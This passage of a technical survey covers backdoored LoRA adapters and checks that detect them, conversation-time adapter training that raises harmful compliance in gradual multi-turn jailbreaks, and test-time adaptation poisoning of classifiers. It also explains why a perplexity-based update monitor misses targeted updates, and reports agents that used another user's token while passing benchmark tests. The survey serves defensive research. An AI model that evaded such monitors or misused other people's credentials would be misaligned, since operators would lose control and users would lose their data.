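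A second check measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies between parts of the model, without running the model. It also separated the 34 adapters perfectly, but it did poorly on the larger model, where a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The random starting values used in training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The cut-off also depended on rank. The one set at rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The behavioural check's cut-offs worked on both other models without adjustment.

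Neither check has a reliable estimate of its false-alarm rate. Lelle set each cut-off just above the scores of the four clean adapters, so none of those four could cause a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all four.

#### Steering a suspect adapter

An operator may want to keep a useful adapter and weaken any backdoor it contains. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, propose a way to do this for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. At each of the model's last eight layers, their method averages the internal values h over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, and takes the difference:

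r = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts).

This difference, the refusal direction, roughly represents how the model separates requests it should refuse from the rest. In the team's tests, backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further from the original model's than a clean adapter did. While the model writes an answer, LoRA-Patch pushes the internal values back towards the original direction. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or change any weights, and preparing the patch takes about 15 seconds.

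The table shows the average success rate of five backdoor attacks before and after the patch, for adapters trained on two different tasks.

| Model | Mathematics adapters | Commonsense adapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 39% | 74% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 40% | 75% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% → 50% | 79% → 71% |

LoRA-Patch is clearly better than three older defences, which changed these averages by less than four percentage points on the mathematics adapters. It also lowered the adapters' average accuracy on their own tasks by no more than 2.3 points. But even in the best case in the table, the attack still succeeded on 39% of triggered requests. When attackers trained their adapters with the defence in mind, the patch lowered the average success rate from 79% to only 62%, compared with 35% for the same attacks without that preparation.

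Huo and colleagues did not test backdoors like Lelle's, which make a filter give the wrong label. These backdoors might not affect the refusal direction in the same way.

### Models that learn from a conversation

In some designs, users supply the training data by sending messages. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied one such chat service in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*. After answering each message, the service trains a small adapter to lower the perplexity of the user's text. It never trains on its own replies, and it discards the adapter when the conversation ends.

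The team used a language model to write 100 conversations of 12 messages, each moving gradually towards a harmful request. The adapter learned from the first 11 messages, and the model then answered the last one. For comparison, the team sent the same messages with learning switched off. Another language model judged whether the final answer complied. Learning raised the compliance rate in all four models tested, by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer. The share of conversations with at least one compliant answer in ten attempts rose by 22 points.

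This comparison alone doesn't show the cause. Li, Liu and colleagues found that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so perhaps any updates would have had the same effect. Feng and colleagues therefore kept the attacker's messages in the conversation but trained the adapter on other texts. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Text the adapter learned from | Complied in a single answer | Complied at least once in ten |
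| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 44% |
| The attacker's messages | 47% | 66% |
| Harmless messages on the same subject | 34% | 44% |
| Harmful messages on another subject | 35% | 48% |
| Harmless messages on another subject | 32% | 44% |

The model received the same messages in every row, so the increase depends on what the adapter learned from them. On average, neither the subject nor the harmful content was enough by itself, but individual models varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, harmless messages on the same subject raised the rate in the last column from 20% to 30%.

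Much of the attack's success also came from the earlier messages in the conversation. When the researchers gave Qwen3 8B the final request without those messages, it complied in 1% of cases with an untrained adapter and 8% with the adapter from that conversation. With the trained adapter, it complied with the final requests of the other 99 conversations in only 2.1% of cases, so the harm was largely specific to the request that the attacker had been working towards. The updates gave no consistent advantage to two other styles of attack, in which the messages before the last avoid openly harmful content.

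Each conversation started with a fresh adapter, so only the attacker's answers changed. The study shows that ordinary chat messages can put harmful behaviour into an adapter, but it did not include a second user.

#### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested even shorter-lived updates, which the system discards after each request. When models trained on a harmful request before answering it, the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer out of ten rose from 4% to 17% on average, even though no attacker had specially worded the requests.

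The effect was uneven. Qwen3 8B rose from 0% to 16% after one training step but fell to 2% after five. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, hardly changed. The researchers also trained two models through a commercial fine-tuning service, where training on the request alone produced no unsafe answers.

Attackers who could supply their own training text did much better, averaging 93% and 95% for two versions of the attack. They have more control than a chat user because they choose the answers that the model learns to imitate.

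Automated judges can overstate these effects. Training on one short text can make a model write gibberish that begins like a compliant answer. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs, and a standard automated judge rated all of them unsafe. They added a second check to exclude such outputs from their results.

#### Screening messages and testing updates

Feng and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was a filter that checked each message separately for unsafe content. It flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. The adapter would already have learned from several messages by then, but the service could still discard the adapter. The test included no honest conversations, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

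The second safeguard, which Antonelli and colleagues designed, compares the model before and after an update. The provider keeps a secret set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of an answer that complies. It measures the perplexity of each opening before and after the update. If D is the fall in perplexity for one question, the score is

d = mean of D / standard deviation of D.

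A high score means the update made compliance more likely across the whole set. Antonelli and colleagues tested the check on four models with attackers who supplied harmful training examples. It caught every attack and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless updates. They did not test attackers who knew about the check, and they expect such attackers could probably evade it.

On the conversations that Feng and colleagues wrote, the same check flagged none of the 100 attacks on Qwen3 8B, including the 73 that succeeded. A new threshold, set using half of the conversations, also caught none of the other half.

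The formula helps explain this. An update that lowers perplexity by an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 10, scores 0.8, just above the original threshold of 0.77. If another update lowers perplexity by 100 on five questions and none of the other 95, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the score is only 0.23. An update that makes the model comply with one particular request is like the second case, and the secret set may not even contain a similar question.

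Checking after every message instead of once at the end did not help, because the original threshold then flagged 80% of the attack conversations and 81% of 400 honest ones.

### Effects on other people's results

Most of the direct evidence that adaptation can carry harm from one person to another comes from image classifiers. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the Distribution Invading Attack. It works on classifiers that adjust to each batch of incoming images, for example to cope with fog or blur. Many of them rescale each internal value z using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the batch:

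z′ = (z − μ) / σ.

The result for one image therefore depends on the others. If three images have values of 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the third image is above average. If someone adds an image with a value of 14, the mean rises to 5 and the third image is now below average, even though its value is still 3.

The researchers tried to make the classifier give one ordinary image a wrong label of their choice. On ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately degraded photos, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials for each of the six adaptation methods tested. Five malicious images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images, ten succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials, and it took 40 to exceed 80%. Relying partly on averages saved from the original training roughly halved the success rate on ImageNet-C, with little loss of accuracy.

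These rates depend on an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows the model's current weights and can see everyone else's images in the batch. The main attack also does not affect later batches, because the classifier computes a new mean for each one. It doesn't transfer directly to most language models, which rescale the values for each token separately.

#### Updates that persist

Some classifiers also change their weights as images arrive and keep the changes for later users. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) considers several people using and updating the same model, including an attacker who can only submit images and can't control their order. This setting is closer to a shared adapter than the one-batch attack is.

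Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier tests had exaggerated the danger. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's original weights but can't see its current weights or other users' images. The Distribution Invading Attack, modified to fit these limits, raised honest users' average error rate on CIFAR-10-C only from 18.3% to 20.1% across seven adaptation methods.

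The team designed a stronger attack for these conditions. It raised the average error rate to 36.3%, but mainly harmed the simplest methods. The error rate rose from 19.7% to 73.9% for Tent, one of these, but by only about one percentage point for CoTTA and ROID, which smooth the model's changes over time. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". An operator's choice of update rule can evidently make a large difference to how much damage an attack does.

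Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, describe an attack that is harder to notice than a general fall in accuracy, which might alert the operator. The attack aims to cause errors only on images that carry a chosen trigger. They report high success rates on three datasets, while the overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal. This amounts to a backdoor planted through inputs that the model adapts to while in use, though the model is again an image classifier.

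#### Participants who exchange updates

In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the changes. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoning in a federated system that adapts while in use. Five of the ten participants were malicious, and half of the images in their batches were poisoned. When the system used the adaptation method Tent and simple averaging of the updates, honest participants' accuracy fell from 68.13% to 55.15% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 types of object, and from 81.19% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten.

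Most of the larger drop seems to come from the exchange of updates. When participants exchanged nothing, the honest ones scored only 1.4 points lower than in the test without attackers. A model that never adapted also scored about one point lower on their data, so the attack probably didn't cause that difference. The results for CoTTA are less clear, because honest participants lost 15.3 points when they exchanged updates but also lost 4.5 points when they didn't, and the attack can't explain the 4.5-point loss.

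A system in which half of the participants are malicious is an extreme case. Participants also send weight changes to the server, which gives them more direct influence on the model than a chat user has.

### The missing end-to-end test

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole path, in which one user's request trains an adapter that the system later retrieves for another user, so this kind of attack has no measured success rate. Each adapter that Feng and colleagues trained was used only in its own conversation. The image classifiers affected other people, but everyone used the same model or combined updates, and no system chose an adapter from a pool.

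## Which web cache defences carry over

Web operators protect caches mainly by controlling who shares an entry, what the key contains, who can cause a write and how long an entry lasts. Unlike checks on stored answers, these controls don't require reading the stored item, so in principle they also work for adapters.

### Keeping users' entries apart

A website can mark a page as private, which tells shared caches not to store it. In 2018, Kettle called switching off caching the most robust defence against poisoning, though he accepted that this was unrealistic for some sites.

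A semantic cache can keep users apart by recording who created each entry. In the rule that Zhang, Liu and colleagues give, a request with key k from user u hits entry i only if

uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ,

where uᵢ is the user who created the entry, kᵢ is its key and τ is the similarity threshold. An attacker can still plant a bad answer, but nobody else can receive it, however similar their questions are.

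Zhang, Liu and colleagues expect isolation to reduce cache hits, slow down answers and create many near-identical entries, but they did not measure these effects. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that isolation is not an option because caches need to be shared. This seems too strong, given how often people in the MeanCache study repeated their own questions.

Isolating caches by group instead of by user can keep most of the savings from sharing. Suppose 500 employees in ten equal departments all ask the same question twice, and entries never expire. Of the 1,000 requests, 10 would miss with a separate cache for each department, compared with 500 with a separate cache for each employee and one with a single shared cache.

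| Who shares a cache | Entries stored | Hits in 1,000 requests | Other people one entry can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole company | 1 | 999 | 499 |
| Each department | 10 | 990 | 49 |
| Nobody | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Dividing the cache by department loses only nine hits and cuts the reach of a bad entry by nine-tenths. The loss is larger for rare questions, because a question each department asks once never hits the cache. In Azure API Management, the optional setting for such divisions is called "vary-by".

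vLLM's prefix cache allows a similar division. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, list a "cache salt" among the inputs to its hash. A salt is an extra value unrelated to the prompt. If an operator gives each customer a different salt, customers who send identical prompts get different keys and share nothing.

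#### Separate collections and ownership filters

Isolation also affects how a service stores agents' memories. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes a service that manages memories for 400 million users of the social network RedNote. If each user has a separate collection, the database must keep separate indexes, a log and settings for each user, however little they have stored. A single collection lets users share these, but their privacy then depends on a filter that limits each search to one user's records.

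Some databases offer a compromise. Qdrant can group each user's records together inside a shared collection. Milvus assigns users to a fixed number of partitions, so several users may share a partition, and the system still needs the filter.

MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that Lin and colleagues summarise, traced leaks between simulated users to a pooled search that returned other people's entries. Any one of three controls was enough to block this route: dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owned the results before the model received them. MemLeak concerns private information, but the same controls should also stop a planted entry from reaching other users, because it has an owner too.

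A label that only identifies an entry's owner to the model gives weaker protection. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose shared memory held several people's login details, in a simulated environment with 99 users. The agents used another person's details mainly when the memory had no login details for the current user in that app and contained a single record worded as if it were the user's own. When the user's own details were present, misuse nearly disappeared. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official test while using someone else's access token, so an operator who checked only whether tasks succeeded would have missed the misuse.

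#### Permissions and identifiers

Companies usually want to share some memories between departments but not others. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance. This risk is greatest when what an agent may retrieve depends on similarity rather than explicit permission.

Permissions also have to cover results that an agent derives from restricted data. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes a system that records which database columns each result came from and withholds the result from departments that are not allowed to see those columns. In a simulation without a language model, this eliminated the leaks that occurred when the system checked only the content of each result. Tracking columns this way required more computing, presumably because departments had to recompute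 results they could no longer reuse.

All these methods fail if the system has the wrong identifier. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) reports that using an agent's identifier instead of the user's mixed up different users' data when several test sessions ran at once. The finished system hides a memory from other agents unless it is marked as shared, and treats a memory with a missing or invalid mark as private. It exposed none in 450 trials with private memories, which suggests a true exposure rate below about 0.7%. However, Lum and Zhang note that this protects only against unauthorised viewing. A false memory marked as shared would still reach every agent working for that user.

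According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), chat memory in Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, used a default conversation identifier that could expose one user's data to others unless developers replaced it. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

Isolating adapters means using each one only for the person or group whose data trained it. The chat service that Feng and colleagues studied did this by discarding each adapter after its conversation. Isolation also stops users from benefiting from what the system learned from others.

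### Exact fields in the key

Websites can send a header called Vary, which names the parts of a request that a cache should add to its key. For example, if a site names the language header, Polish and English readers get separate cache entries.

A semantic cache can do the same by comparing some parts of a request exactly and only the question by similarity:

r₁ and r₂ match if e(r₁) = e(r₂) and sim(f(t₁), f(t₂)) ≥ τ.

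Here e(r) is the list of exact fields in request r, t is the text of its question and f is the embedding model. The exact fields might include the user's role, the operator's standing instructions and the versions of the model and any adapter. A user identifier is another exact field. Matching these fields exactly is safer than adding them to the text that the system embeds, because changing "customer" to "administrator" might hardly change the embedding.

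Each combination of fields in the cache key effectively has its own cache. Three roles, two model versions and four languages would make up to 24 caches. Including fields that don't affect the answer therefore lowers the hit rate, as it does on websites that put too much in the key.

Earlier messages in a conversation affect the answer, but requiring them to match exactly would rarely allow a cached answer to be reused, because two people's conversations are almost never identical. An operator could share cached answers only for opening messages and have the model generate a new answer to each later message. This would also stop an attacker from hiding harmful text in an earlier message that the cache key leaves out.

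#### Adapter identity

vLLM's prefix hash includes the adapter's identifier, which has to change whenever the adapter does. If an operator retrained an adapter and kept its old identifier, the server could reuse cached values computed with the old weights.

A cache can safely leave out an input that has no effect on what it stores. Li, Greenewald and colleagues use this fact with Activated LoRA, a type of adapter that changes the model only from a certain point in the text. For one set of the saved numbers, K, the calculation is

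K = XW before that point, and K = X(W + Δ) after it,

where X represents the text inside the model, W is one of the model's weight matrices and Δ is the adapter's correction. The numbers before that point are the same with or without the adapter, so the team removed the adapter's identity from those keys. In one test, this made the adapter's short replies up to 58 times faster than those of an ordinary adapter. The change is safe only if the software finds the switching point correctly. Otherwise it could store altered numbers under the unmodified model's key.

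Adding exact-match fields to a cache key doesn't make the similarity part of the key safe. An attacker with an ordinary account often has the same role, language and model version as the intended victims, so a planted answer can still reach them. The fields limit how far it spreads, for example by keeping a customer's entry away from administrators. An adapter's identity also doesn't show whether the adapter is harmful or whether it was the right one for the request.

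### Hashes and secret salts

vLLM's fix for predictable keys, a stronger hash, would end similarity matching in a semantic cache. It would also stop systems from choosing adapters, because a request's embedding almost never equals the average embedding that serves as an adapter's key.

The nearest substitute is a secret salt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added the same five random tokens to every text before computing its embedding, when storing entries and when looking them up. An attacker who prepares a request on another copy of the embedding model doesn't know these tokens, so the real system computes a different key from the one the attacker expects.

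On a cache of answers, the salt lowered the attack's hit rate by 9.5 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the position of the tokens. On a semantic KV cache, the reduction was 8.3 to 10.8 points. The unsalted attacks hit more than 80% of the time, so even the best result left a hit rate above 60%.

Salting works much better in vLLM than in a semantic cache. A small change to the input of a good hash changes the output completely, but adding a few meaningless tokens to a prompt may change its embedding only slightly. Giving each customer a different salt would therefore not reliably separate their entries in a semantic cache, but requiring an exact match on a user identifier would.

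A salt may also cause more mistakes for honest users. Adding the same text to every question can make unrelated questions look more alike. Wu, Ying and colleagues found this effect in a chatbot that added past conversations to its keys. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured only the salt's effect on attacks.

### Stricter matching

Web caches already require identical keys. A semantic cache can move in that direction by raising its similarity threshold.

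Wu, Wang and colleagues tested similarity thresholds from 0.20 to 1.00 on GPTCache and found that the attack's success rate stayed stable until the threshold passed 0.95, then dropped sharply. Some attacks probably weaken sooner. The black-box attackers' requests had an average similarity of 0.87 to their targets, so many should fail to match at a threshold of 0.90. The team also notes that knowing the embedding model matters more at strict thresholds such as 0.9. Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw their own attack weaken gradually as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.90.

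Raising the threshold also reduces hits for honest users. In AWS's test, going from 0.80 to 0.95 removed more than a third of all hits. The two studies used different embedding models, so 0.95 may not be equally strict in both. But if the figures are comparable, an operator would have to accept that loss before the threshold did much to stop the attack.

Memory systems that always fetch a fixed number of items could set a minimum similarity score and return nothing when every match falls below it. Systems that retrieve adapters could use the unmodified model when no adapter matches well. Neither change would stop a harmful item that matches the request well.

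### Limits on who can write

Kettle also recommended caching only static content, meaning pages that are the same for everyone. The closest equivalent for an AI service is a store of answers that staff have written or approved. Customers can't add to this store, so an attacker can't plant an answer in it. But the operator has to pay for a new answer to every question that staff did not foresee, unless it also keeps a store that users' requests add to, as Krites does.

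Some items, such as orders to sell stock or answers containing personal details, don't belong in any shared cache. Even if only staff can add to a cache, one employee's mistake or stolen password could affect every user.

The operator can train all adapters itself instead of accepting uploads, as in the design by Bertolissi and colleagues. This prevents malicious uploads but not bad training data, so scanning adapters would still be useful.

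#### Checking skills before use

An agent that learns from its work has to write to its own memory, so the operator can't simply forbid writing. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, instead keep each new skill out of use until it has passed four steps:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required fields.
2. The agent tries a separate set of 14 tasks with and without the skill, which fails if it lowers the success rate.
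3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
4. The system adds the remaining skills one at a time and keeps each only if the whole set then works better.

The team tested this on 50 command-line tasks. Without the checks, the success rate rose from 48% after the first round of learning to 62% after the third, then fell to 50% after the fifth as the agent accumulated 179 skills. With the checks, it reached 72% with 37 skills. Leaving out the second step lowered the success rate by ten percentage points and leaving out the fourth lowered it by eight, because skills that are harmless alone can contradict each other.

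The agent had learned from those same 50 tasks. On 25 new ones, the checked skills raised the success rate from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks. The experiment also had no attacker. A skill that did harm only in rare circumstances might pass a trial on 14 ordinary tasks, just as a backdoored adapter can pass an ordinary accuracy test.

When a skill moves from one group's memory to another's, its record of success may not be enough to justify admitting it. In Zep Agent Skills, a system described by Lin and colleagues, the receiving group decides for itself whether to admit the skill. The record shows why the first agent learned the procedure, but the receiving system must decide whether its own users may run it.

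### Expiry and purging

A web cache keeps each page for a limited time, and its operator can purge a page sooner. The next visitor then gets a fresh copy from the server, which solves the problem if the operator has also fixed the fault.

Shortening the lifetime of stored answers also reduces a bad entry's reach proportionally, but legitimate entries expire sooner too, and an attacker can plant the bad answer again. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that keeping a bad entry in a size-limited cache takes more requests when the service is busy and fewer when the cache is large.

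Purging a stored answer usually removes it completely. The model doesn't read the cache when it writes a new answer, so other entries don't build on the bad one. But the operator has to find every bad entry, and Wu, Ying and colleagues planted more than 500 for a single topic. Purging also can't reverse anything an agent has already done, such as placing a trade.

#### Memories that outlast deletion

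Agent memory is harder to clean because the agent uses old items to write new ones. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial agents in about 3,800 conversations. Deleting all stored memories greatly reduced how much personal information the agents revealed, but all five still revealed some.

A benchmark also called *MemLeak* (2026), but unrelated to the study by Mudgal and colleagues, tested agents that store both text and images. After a user deleted a fact, related texts that remained in memory still revealed it in 18.3% of cases, and related images in 12.0%. In 47% of the image leaks, the fact could not be recovered from the text, so checking only the text would have missed them. Selecting images for deletion by their meaning, instead of deleting only those tagged with the fact, cut image leaks to 2.0% of cases. Both studies concern a user's own information, but a planted falsehood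 could survive deletion in the same way.

A single item can also contain both harmful and useful content. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a rule that an agent wrote for itself. Half of the rule was sound advice, and the other half resulted from a distracting sentence in the agent's training tasks. The agent cited the rule on 75 of 80 test tasks and answered 56 of those 75 correctly. Deleting the rule would have removed the good advice as well.

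Shang and colleagues also ran the skill-removal experiment that Lin and colleagues summarise. Their unchecked agent scored 12.3 percentage points lower in the last round than in its best. Removing the eight skills identified as the original source of the harm recovered 1.7 points. Also removing every skill that the agent had derived from them brought the total recovered to 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led to two others. These remained after the first was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks. With only 50 tasks in the experiment, the margins of error are wide.

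#### Removing data from weights

Deleting a whole adapter is easy, but removing one person's influence from an adapter trained on many people's data is not. The operator would normally have to retrain it without that person's data or restore an earlier copy. A record of who supplied which data would help with either.

Some kinds of memory have the same problem. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores what it learns by changing a matrix of numbers. To correct a fact in that matrix, an operator would need evidence linking particular changes to what the system later recalls.

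If a service also caches answers, some may have come from a harmful adapter and could keep reaching users after the operator removes it. Recording the adapter's identity and version with each cached answer would let the operator find and delete the harmful adapter's answers.

### Provenance and rollback

A provenance record shows who created an item, when, and which other items it came from. According to Shang and colleagues, existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent was using when it wrote a new one, so operators can't reliably find everything a bad skill influenced.

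Such records can also make deletion too broad, as in the LinEra tests where each memory summarised a whole session.

A record of where something came from does not show that it is true. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Karunanidhi in which ranking untrusted sources lower restored some of the accuracy lost to poisoning. A stronger ranking penalty could also exclude genuine evidence from those sources.

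Rollback restores an earlier copy of the whole memory, which avoids having to trace each item. Shang and colleagues call the last 5.6 points of their agent's loss irrecoverable, but restoring a copy of its skills from the third round would presumably have brought back the 62% success rate. The agent would then lose everything it had learned since, both useful and harmful.

A plain restore could also bring back information that a user had deleted in the meantime. Lin and colleagues therefore propose the rule

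restored memory = P(memory at the earlier time),

where P applies all the deletions and permission changes still in force. If someone deleted their address on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy must not bring the address back.

Researchers have tested two ways to repair faulty memory. ChronoMem restores copies of the whole memory but can't reverse effects outside it, such as emails already sent. Wang and colleagues' method traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and redoes only the affected steps. It made the immediate repair better and more efficient, but some faults came back.

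### Evidence for each defence

In this table, "measured" means that an experiment tested the defence or something close to it, though not always against an attacker. "Argued" means that the conclusion is based on how the system works.

| Defence | Stored answers | Retrieved context and memory | Adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate users or groups | Argued: blocks entries from outside the group | Measured: ownership checks stopped leaks between simulated users | Argued: limits harm to the group whose data trained the adapter |
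| Exact fields in the key | Argued: separates roles and versions, but similar harmful questions still match | Argued: limits which items an agent may retrieve | Argued: prevents reuse of numbers computed with another adapter |
| Collision-resistant hash | Argued: ends similarity matching | Argued: ends similarity search | Argued: ends selection by similarity |
| Secret salt | Measured: cut the attack's hit rate by at most 21.0 points | Argued: may hinder attacks prepared on another copy of the embedding model | Argued: does nothing about a harmful adapter that matches well |
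| Higher threshold | Measured: little effect on one attack up to 0.95, then a sharp drop | Argued: useful only if the system can return nothing | Argued: useful only if the system can use the unmodified model |
| Trusted or checked writing | Argued: users can't plant answers in a store that only staff fill | Measured without an attacker: 72% success with checked skills, 50% without checks | Argued: excludes malicious contributors, but not bad training data |
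| Expiry | Argued: reach falls in proportion to lifetime | Argued: derived items may outlast the original | Argued: stops later use, but not the reuse of answers already cached |
| Purging | Argued: complete if the operator finds every bad entry | Measured without an attacker: removing source skills recovered 1.7 of 12.3 points | Argued: easy for a whole adapter, hard for one person's influence |
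| Provenance and rollback | Argued: helps find entries from the same source | Measured without an attacker: removing derived skills too recovered 6.7 of 12.3 points | Argued: allows retraining or a return to an earlier copy |
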